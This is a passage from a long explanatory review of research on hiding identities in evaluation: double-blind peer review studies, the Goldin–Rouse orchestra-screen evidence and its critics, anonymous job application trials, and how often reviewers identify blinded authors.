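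A sighted reviewer who never looks at the name will notice that difference by reading, and will score the famous university's paper half a point higher on average. Under the WSDM method, the half point would count as favouritism. It would equal about 0.67 standard deviations of the blind score, the unit Tomkins and colleagues use. They estimated effects of 0.61 for famous authors, 0.57 for top universities and 0.92 for top companies. So a real quality gap of one point could produce the whole reported effect for authors and universities without any bias, and a half-point gap would produce roughly half of it.

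In simulations without bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found that the WSDM test could give false positives more than half the time, although its nominal false-positive rate was 5 per cent. Adding papers makes the problem worse, because the test then measures the spurious gap more precisely. The test can also fail if the assumed mathematical link between quality and acceptance is wrong, or if reviewers' personal standards affect several of their reviews at once.

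Stelmakh and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a measure of paper quality. It uses only papers on which one sighted and one blind reviewer disagree. If names don't matter, either reviewer is equally likely to have voted to accept. If names help famous authors, the vote to accept will come from the sighted reviewer more often for their papers than for other papers. The test uses each reviewer only once, so one person's habits can't dominate the result.

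Even this test can't correct two problems with the WSDM design. Sighted reviewers bid on papers partly by author, so a famous author's paper may have gone to an admirer in the sighted group and to someone who liked the title in the blind group. The software that matches papers to reviewers can also create differences between the groups, even when all reviewers bid without seeing authors' names.

Stelmakh and colleagues say they are not trying to prove or disprove the bias. Their criticism does not undermine the drop in the number of bids, which comes from a direct comparison of two randomly chosen groups. The tilt in bids towards top institutions is less certain. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for a paper's general appeal by counting its bids from blind reviewers, but each paper received only about six, so this measure is noisy too.

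The odds multipliers for scores are best treated as upper estimates, and their statistical significance as unproven. Sighted reviewers probably do favour prestige, but the main evidence for this comes from other trials. The orthopaedics and finance experiments used the same manuscript in every condition. Uchida's trial at a neuroscience conference compared blind and sighted scores for the same papers, and assigned reviewers at random within each subfield.

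WSDM adopted double-blind review for all its papers from 2018. The American Economic Association had announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review, saying that anonymity was hard to maintain and that reviewers who couldn't see authors' names couldn't spot the authors' conflicts of interest. Such reviewers may also fail to notice their own conflicts. At WSDM, 59 of the 121 reviewers who could see names had a recorded conflict with some paper, compared with 47 of the 121 who couldn't, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

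### How much of the difference is noise

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of review on 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, whose members study this kind of judgement. Each submission received at least three reviews with the authors' names shown and three with them hidden.

Only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems. The conference had room for 108 talks, about a fifth of the submissions, so two lists drawn at random would have shared about 20 per cent. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers, rather than the presence of names, could explain most of the difference between the lists. In Uchida's trial, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper was only about 0.25. If reviewers at this conference agreed about as much, two panels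 of three working under identical rules would share only a little over 40 per cent of their top fifth.

Uchida estimated that if the neuroscience conference had relied only on blind scores, it would have rejected about 30 per cent of the papers that sighted reviewers would have accepted. Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 points to individual reviewers' quirks. Pleskac told UKSG, in *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), that the variation between reviewers was "by far the biggest effect we measured". His team recommended anonymous review and suggested a lottery among the best submissions.

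Prestige alone doesn't explain the smaller effects of names at Pleskac's conference. Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with senior co-authors, as prestige would predict, but they also favoured first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists. Compared with blind reviewers, they rated Asian first authors lower relative to white ones.

The results for sex were mixed. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings under both systems, and their advantage was larger when reviewers couldn't see names. But submissions with a larger share of male co-authors did worse under blind review than under sighted review. In a more conventional version of the analysis, the differences by sex, race and senior co-authorship are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so they are better treated as leads for other researchers than as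 settled findings.

The findings on students conflict. At Uchida's conference, sighted reviewers marked students down, and sighted review would have accepted them 12 percentage points less often than more senior applicants. With blind scores alone, the gap would have been about one point. In the second experiment, Uchida traced most of the students' lower scores to goals other than picking the best papers, particularly getting good talks. Pleskac and colleagues, however, found that seeing names helped student first authors, perhaps because reviewers in that field wanted to encourage newcomers.

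The effect of blinding also depends on how selective the venue is. The conference Uchida studied accepted about 61 per cent of submissions, and at that rate hiding names would have had little effect on the acceptance gap between top-20 institutions and the rest. If it had accepted only 30 per cent, blinding would have cut the gap from 17 percentage points to 7. Reviewers favoured top institutions mainly among high-scoring papers, most of which a lenient conference accepts anyway.

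### When rules change or names leak

Randomised trials of blinding are rare, so many researchers have compared a conference before and after it changed its rules. The database conference SIGMOD began double-blind review in 2001. Five years later, Madden and DeWitt found that senior researchers were getting papers accepted at about the same rate as before. Tung then analysed the same data with a more standard statistical test and concluded the opposite. On the scale Tomkins and colleagues use, Tung's result implies that visible names had multiplied famous authors' odds of acceptance by about five.

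That is larger than the effect of a Nobel laureate's name in the finance experiment, which is a reason to doubt it. A conference's field, competition and senior researchers change over five years, and a comparison across years can't easily separate those changes from the effect of hiding names.

Reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) are officially double-blind, but authors may post their papers online under their own names before review begins. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided submissions to the 2026 conference, drawn from a pool of more than 18,000, into papers posted before review, which they treated as open in practice, and papers that stayed offline until the decisions, which they treated as blind. They also ranked authors' institutions in ten tiers.

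Ratings rose with prestige in both groups, but more steeply when reviewers could have found the authors. On ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, each step up in the average tier of a paper's authors went with 0.071 more points for open papers and 0.050 more for blind ones. From the bottom tier to the top, the difference is about 0.64 points for open papers and 0.45 for blind ones. Most of the advantage was therefore present without an early preprint, perhaps because prestigious institutions produce better papers. Visible names could explain at most the remaining 0.19 points on this measure.

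A fifth of a point can still matter, since prestige made the most difference to papers with middling ratings and little difference to those that were clearly good or clearly bad. But the difference between open and blind papers is statistically significant only when prestige is measured by the average author's institution or the most prestigious author's, not by the first author's.

The larger problem is that authors choose whether to post early. A well-known laboratory may post its strongest work early and hold back the rest, which alone would make the slope steeper among posted papers. An earlier study of five years of ICLR, which Zhao and colleagues cite, estimated that early posting had only a small effect on acceptance, and that the effect was similar for high- and low-reputation authors. This doesn't fit well with the idea that early posting mainly helps famous authors. Zhao and colleagues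 couldn't hold a paper's quality fixed using human reviews, so they used AI models as reviewers to do so.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examines decisions at ICLR among papers with equal scores. Less prestigious authors had a disadvantage of 3.4 points where a preprint made them identifiable and 0.2 points where there was no preprint. Women had no disadvantage in either group. This pattern is consistent with names influencing the decisions, but the paper warns that it doesn't establish the cause. Its tests also didn't support the idea that less prestigious authors had to clear a higher bar. Wherever those tests found a reliable difference by prestige, it suggested that more prestigious authors faced the higher bar.

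### Whether hiding names costs agreement

Blinding appears to make reviews only slightly less reliable. Some loss is expected, because reviewers who share more information should agree more often. At Uchida's conference, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.26 when they were sighted and 0.23 when they were blind. The average size of their disagreements was almost the same in both groups. Pleskac and colleagues found moderate reliability in both systems once they averaged the scores of three or more reviewers, and concluded that showing authors' names did not improve reliability enough to justify the risk of favouritism.

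Greater agreement wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because shared favouritism also makes reviewers agree more. In the original worked example, with an error variance of 1, two blind reviewers' estimates have a correlation of 0.56. Two sighted reviewers who use the university's name correctly reach 0.67, because both make the same adjustment. If they give the name twice the weight it deserves, their correlation rises to 0.76, but each is slightly less accurate than a blind reviewer.

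Adding reviewers is a more dependable way to reduce noise. Tomkins and colleagues estimate that, with WSDM's level of disagreement, the average score from two blind reviewers correlates at 0.5 with a paper's underlying quality, rising to 0.63 with four reviewers.

### Status, sex and race

The evidence that names affect reviews is strongest for famous individuals. Okike's and Huber's teams found that reviewers received the same manuscript much more favorably when it carried a famous author's name. The evidence on institutions is more mixed. Showing names helped authors from mid-ranked institutions at the *American Economic Review* and those from top-20 institutions at Uchida's conference, but Nielsen and colleagues found almost no effect in their survey. Career stage has no consistent effect, since students did worse when identified in one trial and better in another.

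None of the trials on real submissions shows a clear benefit to women from blinding. Blank found a slight advantage for women under double-blind review, too small to distinguish from chance. Uchida's estimates were also too imprecise to show an effect. At WSDM, having a female author multiplied the odds of a positive review by an estimated 0.78 when reviewers could see authors' names, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.1, which is consistent with either a serious penalty or none.

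Tomkins and colleagues combined their estimate with earlier ones and concluded that the penalty for women is statistically significant overall. Several of the earlier estimates come from observational studies, whose results could have other explanations. Budden and colleagues found that the journal *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers with female first authors after it adopted double-blind review in 2001. Webb and colleagues replied that comparable journals had a similar increase without changing their rules.

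One experiment in the combined analysis, by Knobloch-Westerwick and colleagues, avoids this problem by randomly assigning male and female names to conference abstracts. Readers rated the abstracts with male names as having more scientific merit. So there is some evidence of bias against women, but little evidence from real reviewing that hiding names removes it. The main result on race is Pleskac's finding about Asian first authors, which comes from one conference and weakens after statistical correction.

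### Whether blind scores predict quality

In Uchida's trial, blind and sighted scores were equally good at predicting citations five years later. A paper that ranked ten percentiles higher in either set of scores ranked about 2.6 percentiles higher in citations. For publication, weighted by the journal's standing, the same ten-percentile difference predicted a rise of 2.2 percentiles with blind scores and 1.8 with sighted ones, too close to show that either was better. Pleskac and colleagues likewise found that the two kinds of score were similarly good at predicting which submissions would later be published and how judges would rate a subset of the posters.

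At Pleskac's conference, neither kind of score predicted the quality of the talks, the size of the audience or the number of questions. This is a weaker test than it seems, because only highly rated submissions became talks, and differences within a group that has passed the same selection are hard to predict.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a famous author may attract them regardless of merit. In Uchida's trial, papers from top-20 institutions received about 13 more citations on average than papers from lower-ranked ones. If part of that difference comes from the institution's reputation, reviewers who could see where the authors worked should have predicted citations better than blind reviewers, but they did not.

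## Orchestra auditions and anonymous job applications

Orchestras and employers hide candidates' identities for much the same reason that journals hide authors'. The best-known evidence comes from American orchestras, and people often cite it as proof that hiding identity works. Trials of anonymous job applications are more recent, and in a large French one, hiding names hurt the people it was meant to help. All of these studies concern people being judged for a job, not people asking for advice.

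### How a screened audition works

Until about the 1960s, the music director, or chief conductor, of a leading American orchestra picked most of its players. Candidates auditioned, but most were male students of a select group of teachers, according to Goldin and Rouse. In the 1970s and 1980s, orchestras began advertising vacancies in union papers, so a post that would once have attracted fewer than 20 candidates might attract more than 100. They also set up audition committees of players. But a committee could still recognise a favourite by sight or from a CV, so most orchestras also began to hide candidates behind a screen.

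The original problem was therefore favouritism towards people with the right teachers, which is closer to status bias than to sex bias. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, add that players and their unions wanted to curb the music director's power. The Boston Symphony Orchestra used a screen as early as 1952, for unknown reasons. Most other leading orchestras followed between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

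The intermediary in a screened audition is the orchestra's personnel manager, who gives each candidate a number and is the only one who knows whose it is. The candidate plays behind a heavy cloth or a large room divider. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps. Where there is no carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps himself. Each candidate plays set excerpts for five to ten minutes, which leaves little room for a personal style. Committee members are sometimes tempted to guess who is playing, but musicians and managers told Goldin and Rouse that such guesses were usually wrong.

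The screen covers only part of the hiring process. In Goldin and Rouse's records, orchestras used one in 84 per cent of preliminary rounds and 78 per cent of semifinals, but in only 17 per cent of finals, which the music director attends. Names are also visible before the first round, when the orchestra reads CVs and may listen to tapes. Fang and O'Flaherty give the example of a 2014 vacancy at the Metropolitan Opera, for which 208 people applied but only 67, about a third, played behind a screen in the preliminary round.

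Status can also let a musician skip a round. Orchestras invite some musicians straight to a semifinal or final because they play in a comparable orchestra or did well in an earlier audition. These invitations account for about 27 per cent of the semifinal entries in Goldin and Rouse's data.

### The same musicians with and without a screen

Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight major orchestras, dating from the late 1950s to 1995. After exclusions, the records covered 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds. Counting each musician's appearance in each round separately gives 14,121 "person-rounds".

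In the simplest comparison, women were 2.2 percentage points less likely than men to win the job in auditions that used a screen in every round, and 0.6 points more likely in the others. Either the screen hurt women, or it encouraged weaker women to audition. Goldin and Rouse favour the second explanation, but say they couldn't show that the pool of women had changed.

To avoid this problem, Goldin and Rouse compared each musician's results with and without a screen. If the women did better behind a screen and the men did not, a change in the pool can't be the reason. The first four columns below show the success rates of musicians who played a given type of round both with and without a screen. The last column gives Goldin and Rouse's estimate of how much the screen helped women relative to men, after allowing for factors such as the year, the instrument and the musician's previous auditions.

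| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen | Gain for women relative to men, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% | +11.1 (6.7) |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% | −2.5 (25.1) |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% | −23.5 (13.3) |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% | +33.1 (18.1) |

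The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The gain in the first row could therefore be anywhere from about −2 to 24 points. This row is the source of the famous claim that a screen makes a woman 50 per cent more likely to advance.

The final-round estimate is larger but even less certain, because it is based on only eight wins. Women won 4 of their 17 appearances with a screen and 2 of 23 without, while men won none of 12 with a screen and 2 of 15 without. If one or two juries had chosen differently, the estimate would have changed substantially.

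The screen appears to have hurt women in semifinals, and the evidence for this is about as strong as the evidence that it helped them in other rounds. Goldin and Rouse report that the result holds across periods, instruments, positions and orchestras. They suggest that some committees wanted more women in the final and helped those whose playing they already trusted, which was possible only when they could see who was playing. This explanation is plausible, but the records provide no test of it.

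Only 6 per cent of the musicians played the same type of round both with and without a screen, and only they provide evidence about its effect. They account for 984 person-rounds, 67 of them in finals.

Even these musicians often played with a screen at one orchestra and without one at another. An orchestra that uses a screen may treat women more fairly for other reasons. In the first two rows, all the unscreened rounds came from a single orchestra. Three orchestras changed their rules during the period and kept good enough records for Goldin and Rouse to compare the same musician at the same orchestra before and after the change. Across those three, the screen raised women's chances of advancing by about 4 percentage points relative to men's, with a standard error of 3.9.

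Goldin and Rouse estimate that using a screen in every round raised a woman's chance of winning the job, not just of advancing, by 1.1 percentage points relative to a man's, with a standard error of 1.3. A true gain of one point would be large, because any one candidate had less than a 3 per cent chance of winning, but there are too few records to distinguish a gain of that size from zero.

### What the orchestra rosters add

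Goldin and Rouse also used rosters, the lists of players printed in concert programmes, which covered 11 orchestras and 1,128 new players between 1970 and 1996. They tested whether women filled a larger share of vacancies once an orchestra used a screen, allowing for each orchestra's trend over time.

"Orchestrating Impartiality" (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) estimates that using a screen in auditions raised the chance that a new player was a woman by 7.5 percentage points. Women's share of new players rose from about 10 per cent before 1970 to about 35 per cent in the 1990s. The claim that screens explain 30 per cent of this rise comes from dividing 7.5 by 25. But the 7.5-point estimate is only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

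Rosters are weaker evidence than audition records because they list only the winners. If better female candidates began to apply at about the time an orchestra began using a screen, its roster would show the same rise. Goldin and Rouse get a similar figure, about a third, from the audition records, but that calculation relies on a one-point gain in the chance of winning the job, which is smaller than its standard error.

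### How much of the finding survives

The study became famous for its largest numbers. Pallesen, in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, quotes a *Guardian* article claiming that using a screen in just the preliminary round makes a woman 50 per cent more likely to reach the finals. He argues that the study has no statistically significant evidence that screens help women. He points out that the simplest comparison favours men, that the samples of musicians who played both ways are too small to support a conclusion, and that the estimates for winning a job are not significant.

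Pallesen also objects to the one result in the main analysis that passes the usual 5 per cent test, with a p-value of 0.042. This means that if there were no effect, chance would produce a result at least as strong about 4 per cent of the time. Because the analysis contains at least eight such tests, he multiplies the figure by eight, a standard correction, and gets about 0.33. This is rather harsh, since the eight tests are four rounds analysed in two ways, and multiplying by four gives 0.17. But the result also only compares women's success in finals with and without a screen, so it doesn't test whether women gained more than men. None of the gains in the last column of the table passes the 5 per cent test.

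Pallesen's argument from the simplest comparison is less convincing. That comparison can't show that screens favour men, because different people entered the two kinds of audition. Goldin and Rouse concede most of his other points in their article, where they mention the small samples, the imprecise estimates and the semifinals. They argue that the evidence as a whole favours the screen, since most of the estimates are positive and large enough to matter. This argument has some force, but the estimates come from overlapping groups of orchestras and musicians, so they don't independently confirm one another. A lack of statistical significance also doesn't show that the screen had no effect.

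There are other reasons to expect that the screen had an effect. Several renowned conductors said openly that women played less well or didn't belong in orchestras. Goldin and Rouse also checked whether orchestras had a practical reason to prefer men. Women took 0.067 leaves of absence a year and men 0.061, a difference that chance could explain, and both stayed with their orchestras about equally long.

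The study suggests that screens probably helped women in some rounds at some orchestras, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The 50 per cent figure is an estimate from one type of round and shouldn't be used to predict results at other institutions. The study also didn't measure how well the new players performed, which a fair test of the screen would require. Goldin and Rouse couldn't test whether the screen served its original purpose, because they knew the candidates' sex but not their teachers. They could only suggest that it may also have helped musicians from outside the mainstream schools.

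### Asian musicians

Fang and O'Flaherty used the same rosters to test whether screens helped Asian musicians. They contacted the orchestras' archives, worked out when eight of the 11 had adopted screens, and identified Asian players by surname. After adjusting for year and orchestra, they estimate that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used a screen. The plausible range is roughly two to seven times, and the estimate is much firmer statistically than Goldin and Rouse's results for women.

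The estimated increase in the Asian share of players was small, though, at 0.57 percentage points, or about half a musician in an orchestra of 100. Fang and O'Flaherty had no audition records, so they couldn't compare the same person with and without a screen. Unlike Goldin and Rouse, they also didn't allow each orchestra its own trend, so an orchestra whose Asian membership was already rising faster than elsewhere could distort the estimate.

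They acknowledge that more Asian musicians may have applied once orchestras began using screens, but argue that this would still be a benefit if the musicians had stayed away because they expected unfair treatment. They also write that Goldin and Rouse established that blind auditions brought in more women, but the earlier study reports no such proof.

### The French trial

Claims about anonymous CVs can spread on even weaker evidence. Pallesen says that an experiment reported in the *New York Times* never took place. The newspaper reported that 54 per cent of women were offered interviews when their CVs had no identifying details, compared with 5 per cent when the details were visible.

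After riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities in 2005, a French law of March 2006 required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. The state employment agency instead tested a voluntary scheme with real vacancies over ten months in 2009 and 2010. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a summary from the trial researchers' own research centre, reports that 62 per cent of the firms invited agreed to take part. Agency staff picked suitable candidates for each vacancy, and the firm then received, at random, either ordinary CVs or copies without the name, sex, age, address and other personal details.

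The researchers counted candidates as belonging to a minority if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. These candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than other candidates' with ordinary CVs and about 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The hiring gap widened by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a newspaper report on the trial, puts minority candidates' chance of an interview at one in 10 with ordinary CVs and one in 22 with anonymous ones. Other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

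Anonymity did reduce some favouritism. The Connexion reports that men became less inclined to recruit men, women to recruit women, and young people to recruit the young. A blinded procedure can evidently reduce one bias and create a new disadvantage in the same decisions.

One of the two explanations Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon offer in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015) is that the firms that volunteered for the trial already tended to favour minority candidates, and hiding names stopped them from doing so. Firms that discriminated against minorities had little reason to volunteer, so the trial can't show how a compulsory scheme would have affected them. The French government nevertheless drew on the results when it abandoned the policy in 2015.

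### How anonymity removes an excuse

The other explanation is that anonymity kept recruiters from making allowances for weaknesses in a CV. Minority candidates in the trial were more likely to have gaps in their employment. A recruiter who saw a foreign name or an address in a deprived area could put a gap down to a harder start in life and excuse it. With the name and address removed, the recruiter still saw the gap but not the details that might have excused it. According to The Connexion, the researchers thought recruiters might make similar allowances for poor presentation or mistakes in French.

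This can happen without any hostility. Suppose half of minority candidates have a gap in their CV, compared with a fifth of other candidates. A recruiter normally deducts ten points for a gap, but only four if she knows the candidate comes from a poor neighbourhood. When she can see names and addresses, both groups lose an average of two points. If she can't see them and deducts ten points for every gap, she treats identical CVs identically, but minority candidates lose an average of five points while the others still lose two.

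Interview rates can't show whether the recruiters' allowances were accurate. If a candidate with a gap and a hard start in life works as well as one without a gap, hiding the background makes the judgement worse. If not, the allowances were a kind of favouritism, though the firm may have been happy to practise it. Either way, removing an identity cue changed what the remaining information meant. The same could happen to a minister's question if it contains an odd restriction that makes sense only for someone in her office.

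*Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review by the economist Ulf Rinne for IZA World of Labor, describes a related British experiment in which employers saw performance targets that applicants had set for themselves. Women did better when employers knew their sex, apparently because employers assumed that women would fall less far short of their targets than men. When applicants' sex was hidden, employers could not tell cautious targets from boastful ones.

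Evaluators may also guess at information that is withheld from them. Some American rules stop employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Rinne reports that these rules reduced employment among young, low-skilled black men. Employers who could no longer see who had a record appear to have assumed more often that men from groups where records are common had one, which hurt the men who did not.

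### When employers can't opt out

A pilot in Helsinki avoided the problem of relying on volunteers by requiring managers to use anonymous applications for 13 job titles between February and December 2020. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compared the change in hiring for those jobs with the change for other city jobs. It estimates that anonymity eliminated the gap in hiring between applicants with foreign and Finnish names. Anonymity had no visible effect on gender balance, or on new employees' pay or how long they stayed.

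Kanninen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the French one because managers in their pilot had to use anonymous applications. After the pilot, the city let managers choose, and their personal characteristics began to predict whether they used anonymous applications.

The design of the forms may also have mattered. Helsinki's human resources department gave managers a summary of each application that left out the applicant's name, address, age, language skills and place of study. It showed the length of previous jobs but not the dates. Managers therefore couldn't easily see gaps in employment, so they had less need for the context that would have excused a gap. Kanninen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it suggests that anyone who hides an identity should also look for details that people will misread without it.

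The pilot was small, with 99 vacancies and 62 hires. About 7 per cent of the city's applicants had foreign-sounding names, so if hiring had matched that share, only about four of the new employees would have had one. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate loss in the quality of hiring. The city had planned to choose the anonymous vacancies at random, but gave this up when there were fewer vacancies than expected.

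Announcing the policy changed who applied. Applications rose, as theories of how candidates respond to blinding predict, but the new applicants weren't mainly the people the city had in mind. The share of women increased, and the share of applicants with foreign names fell.

### Sweden, Germany, Canada and Australia

Managers in Helsinki saw the full application before the interview, as they do in most such schemes, so a biased manager could have rejected people later. Kanninen and colleagues found no sign of this, but signs of it appeared in other trials. When parts of the local administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, used anonymous applications between 2004 and 2006, women and immigrants were both more likely to get interviews, but only women received more job offers. Rinne describes a similar pattern at an American restaurant chain. Hiding applicants' ages helped older people get interviews,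 but they then received fewer offers than younger candidates, though their disadvantage was smaller than under the ordinary procedure.

In Germany, eight public and private organisations volunteered for a 12-month trial of anonymous job applications that began in November 2010. Anonymity could help minority candidates where an organisation had previously discriminated against them, hurt them where it had made efforts to recruit them, and change little where it had treated candidates equally. Standard forms without personal questions hid identity efficiently, while blacking out details on finished applications was slow, costly and prone to error.

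In 2017, Canada's federal government tested hiding applicants' names in a randomised pilot across 17 organisations. This made essentially no difference to minority candidates' chances of passing the first screening, but it lowered everyone else's. Measuring only the gap between the groups would therefore make it look as if the pilot had helped more minority candidates pass, when it had not.

In November 2016, the Australian government ran a more artificial test. Public servants from 14 organisations drew up shortlists of hypothetical applicants for a senior post, some from ordinary applications and some from versions without information about sex, race or ethnicity. This design can isolate the effect of those details on a shortlist, but because there was no real job, it can't show who would have been hired or how well they would have worked.

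Rinne advises employers to find out, before deciding to hide names, whether they currently discriminate against minority candidates, favour them or treat them equally. To do this, employers need good records from a period of ordinary hiring, which few in these trials had.

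## How often reviewers guess who wrote the paper

Reviewers sometimes recognise a colleague's work even when the name is hidden, which weakens blinding. Estimates of how often this happens range from about one review in ten to more than half, partly because researchers measure different things. Some report the share of reviews in which the reviewer makes a guess, some report the share in which the reviewer guesses correctly, and some report accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct. The share of reviews with a correct guess equals the share with any guess multiplied by the accuracy.

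### Three software conferences

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues report all of these rates in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* for three 2016 computing conferences: ASE (Automated Software Engineering), OOPSLA (Object-Oriented Programming, Systems, Languages, and Applications) and PLDI (Programming Language Design and Implementation). On the review form, reviewers were asked whether they thought they knew who at least one author was and, if so, to name that person. A guess counted as correct if it matched any of the paper's authors.

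| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 1,029 | 636 | 1,154 |
| Reviews with a guess | 13.6% | 30.0% | 25.7% |
| Reviews with a correct guess | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
| Accuracy of the guesses | 72.1% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |

Out of every 1,000 reviews at ASE, about 136 contained a guess, of which 98 were right and 38 wrong. Critics of blinding can therefore cite the 72 per cent of guesses that were right, while supporters can cite the 90 per cent of reviews that contained no correct guess. Accuracy was high because reviewers guessed only when they thought they knew, so it doesn't show how accurate guesses in the other 864 reviews would have been.

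The last row is higher because every paper had at least three reviewers, and only one had to recognise an author. PLDI papers had four reviews on average. If every paper's authors had been equally easy to recognise, about 57 per cent of papers would have had at least one correct guess. The actual figure was 44 per cent, because the guesses clustered on papers that were easy to identify. At PLDI, 13 per cent of papers received 40 per cent of the guesses, so Le Goues and colleagues suggest that anonymising a few papers better would prevent many guesses.

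Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often. At PLDI they guessed in 34 per cent of their reviews, compared with 25 per cent for reviewers who called themselves knowledgeable and 20 per cent for informed outsiders. Experts' guesses were not reliably more accurate, except that outsiders at PLDI were right only about half the time. But because experts guessed more often, they also guessed correctly in more of their reviews, about 25 per cent at PLDI compared with about 17 per cent for knowledgeable reviewers. An editor who chooses the most expert reviewers is therefore also choosing those most likely to identify the authors.

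Two of the conferences also accepted papers more often when reviewers guessed who wrote them. PLDI accepted 7 per cent of the papers on which nobody guessed, 22 per cent of those with a correct guess and 25 per cent of those on which every guess was wrong, so favouritism towards authors whom reviewers recognised seems unlikely to explain the difference. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers may associate good work with researchers they know, and so guess more readily when they like a paper.

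These rates depend on reviewers' willingness to answer. At OOPSLA, 17 per cent of committee members opted out of the question. If the table counts their reviews as having no guess, the guess rate among the rest was closer to 36 per cent. But the question may have prompted some reviewers to wonder about authors they would otherwise have ignored. The people who ran the conferences and wrote the study acknowledge that they all support double-blind review.

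### Older studies

Snodgrass, in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (2006), gathered earlier studies from medicine, psychology, economics and other fields, in which blinding succeeded 53 to 79 per cent of the time, averaging 62 per cent. Success generally meant that the reviewer guessed wrong or made no guess, so reviewers correctly identified the author in roughly 21 to 47 per cent of cases.

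Both ends of that range need qualifying. The 79 per cent comes from a trial by Justice and colleagues at five biomedical journals, and covers only authors unknown to a second reviewer who could see their names. For authors that reviewer knew, the figure was 53 per cent. The figure for the *American Journal of Public Health* was also 53 per cent, but only when every guess, right or wrong, was counted as a failure of blinding. Counting only correct guesses as failures raises it to 61 per cent. Applying that definition to every study, and including all the authors in each, narrows the range to between 54 and 76 per cent.

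Blank's trial at the *American Economic Review*, which found that hiding names hurt authors at middle-ranked institutions, is near the bottom of this range. Of the reviewers who received blinded papers, 50.9 per cent said they knew the author and 45.6 per cent were right. About 90 per cent of their guesses were therefore correct, not much higher than at OOPSLA, but they guessed far more often. Blank's assistants had removed identifying details only from the first page or two.

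The orthopaedics trial by Okike and colleagues used a fabricated manuscript, so no reviewer could have recognised the authors from reading an earlier draft or hearing it presented. The trial is therefore less likely to understate the effect of famous names than a similar trial on real papers.

### Why the rates differ

Authors are easy to recognise in some fields. Functional Ecology's *Single vs double-blind peer review* (2019) warned, as the journal began its own trial, that ecologists are often associated with a particular organism, place or question. Fox (2023), one of the researchers, reports in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* that about 60 per cent of reviewers of blinded papers knew or suspected who the authors were. Of these guesses, 90 per cent were at least partly right, so about 54 per cent of reviewers had some correct idea of who wrote the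 paper. Reviewers mentioned the study site, organism, methods and references as clues.

Authors also reveal their own identities. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, report that about a third of the manuscripts checked at two radiology journals contained identifying details, such as the author's initials or a reference to "previous work", even though the journals had told authors to remove them. Editors could name the authors or institution in 74 per cent of those cases, or a quarter of all manuscripts checked. In a study of six psychology journals, 36 per cent of reviewers identified an author, but only 26 per cent did once the researchers excluded papers with obvious slips by authors or editorial staff.

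Better editing would therefore prevent only some guesses. At ASE, reviewers most often guessed from the paper's topic (75 responses), which an editor can't remove. Another 31 reviewers mentioned an obvious giveaway that an editor could delete, such as a link to the authors' code, 21 had already read or reviewed a draft, and three had seen a talk. Removing references to an author's earlier work also makes it harder to judge what is new, and the ASE organisers recalled a couple of cases in which learning the authors' names helped reviewers understand a paper's contribution.

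Preprints make it easy to find an author's name, but many reviewers don't look. In a 2011 study by Holm, people with a search engine took about a minute or less to find out who wrote an economics paper. But *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) reports that most reviewers at a 2023 theoretical computer science conference said they had no idea who the authors were, even though authors were free to post their papers and give talks about them. Few of the ecology reviewers said they had seen a version with the authors' names on it.

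The gap between 54 per cent in ecology and 10 per cent at ASE probably reflects the wording of the question as well as differences between the fields. The software conferences asked for a name, the ecology journal counted suspicions, and the theory conference let reviewers choose between knowing the authors, having a reasonable guess and having no idea. A reviewer with a vague hunch might leave the first form blank, report a suspicion on the second and tick "no idea" on the third.

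### What leakage does to the benefit

Suppose that a share g of reviewers recognise the author of a blinded paper, that they do so at random, and that they then behave exactly as if they had seen the name. Blinding has no effect on these reviewers, so it removes only part of the bias:

bias removed = (1 − g) × full bias

If a trial finds that blinding narrows a gap by 10 percentage points, and a quarter of reviewers recognised the authors, the full bias was 10 / (1 − 0.25), or about 13 points. With Blank's rate of 45.6 per cent, it would be about 18 points. The right value for g is the share of all reviews with a correct guess. Mistakenly using the accuracy of the guesses, at 75 per cent, would give a full bias of 40 points.

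The correction matters when applying the result to other journals. The journal in the trial gains 10 points whatever the value of g, but a journal whose reviewers recognise fewer authors could expect a larger gain. The correction may be too large, because reviewers may give a suspected identity less weight than a printed name, or may recognise the author only after forming an opinion of the paper.

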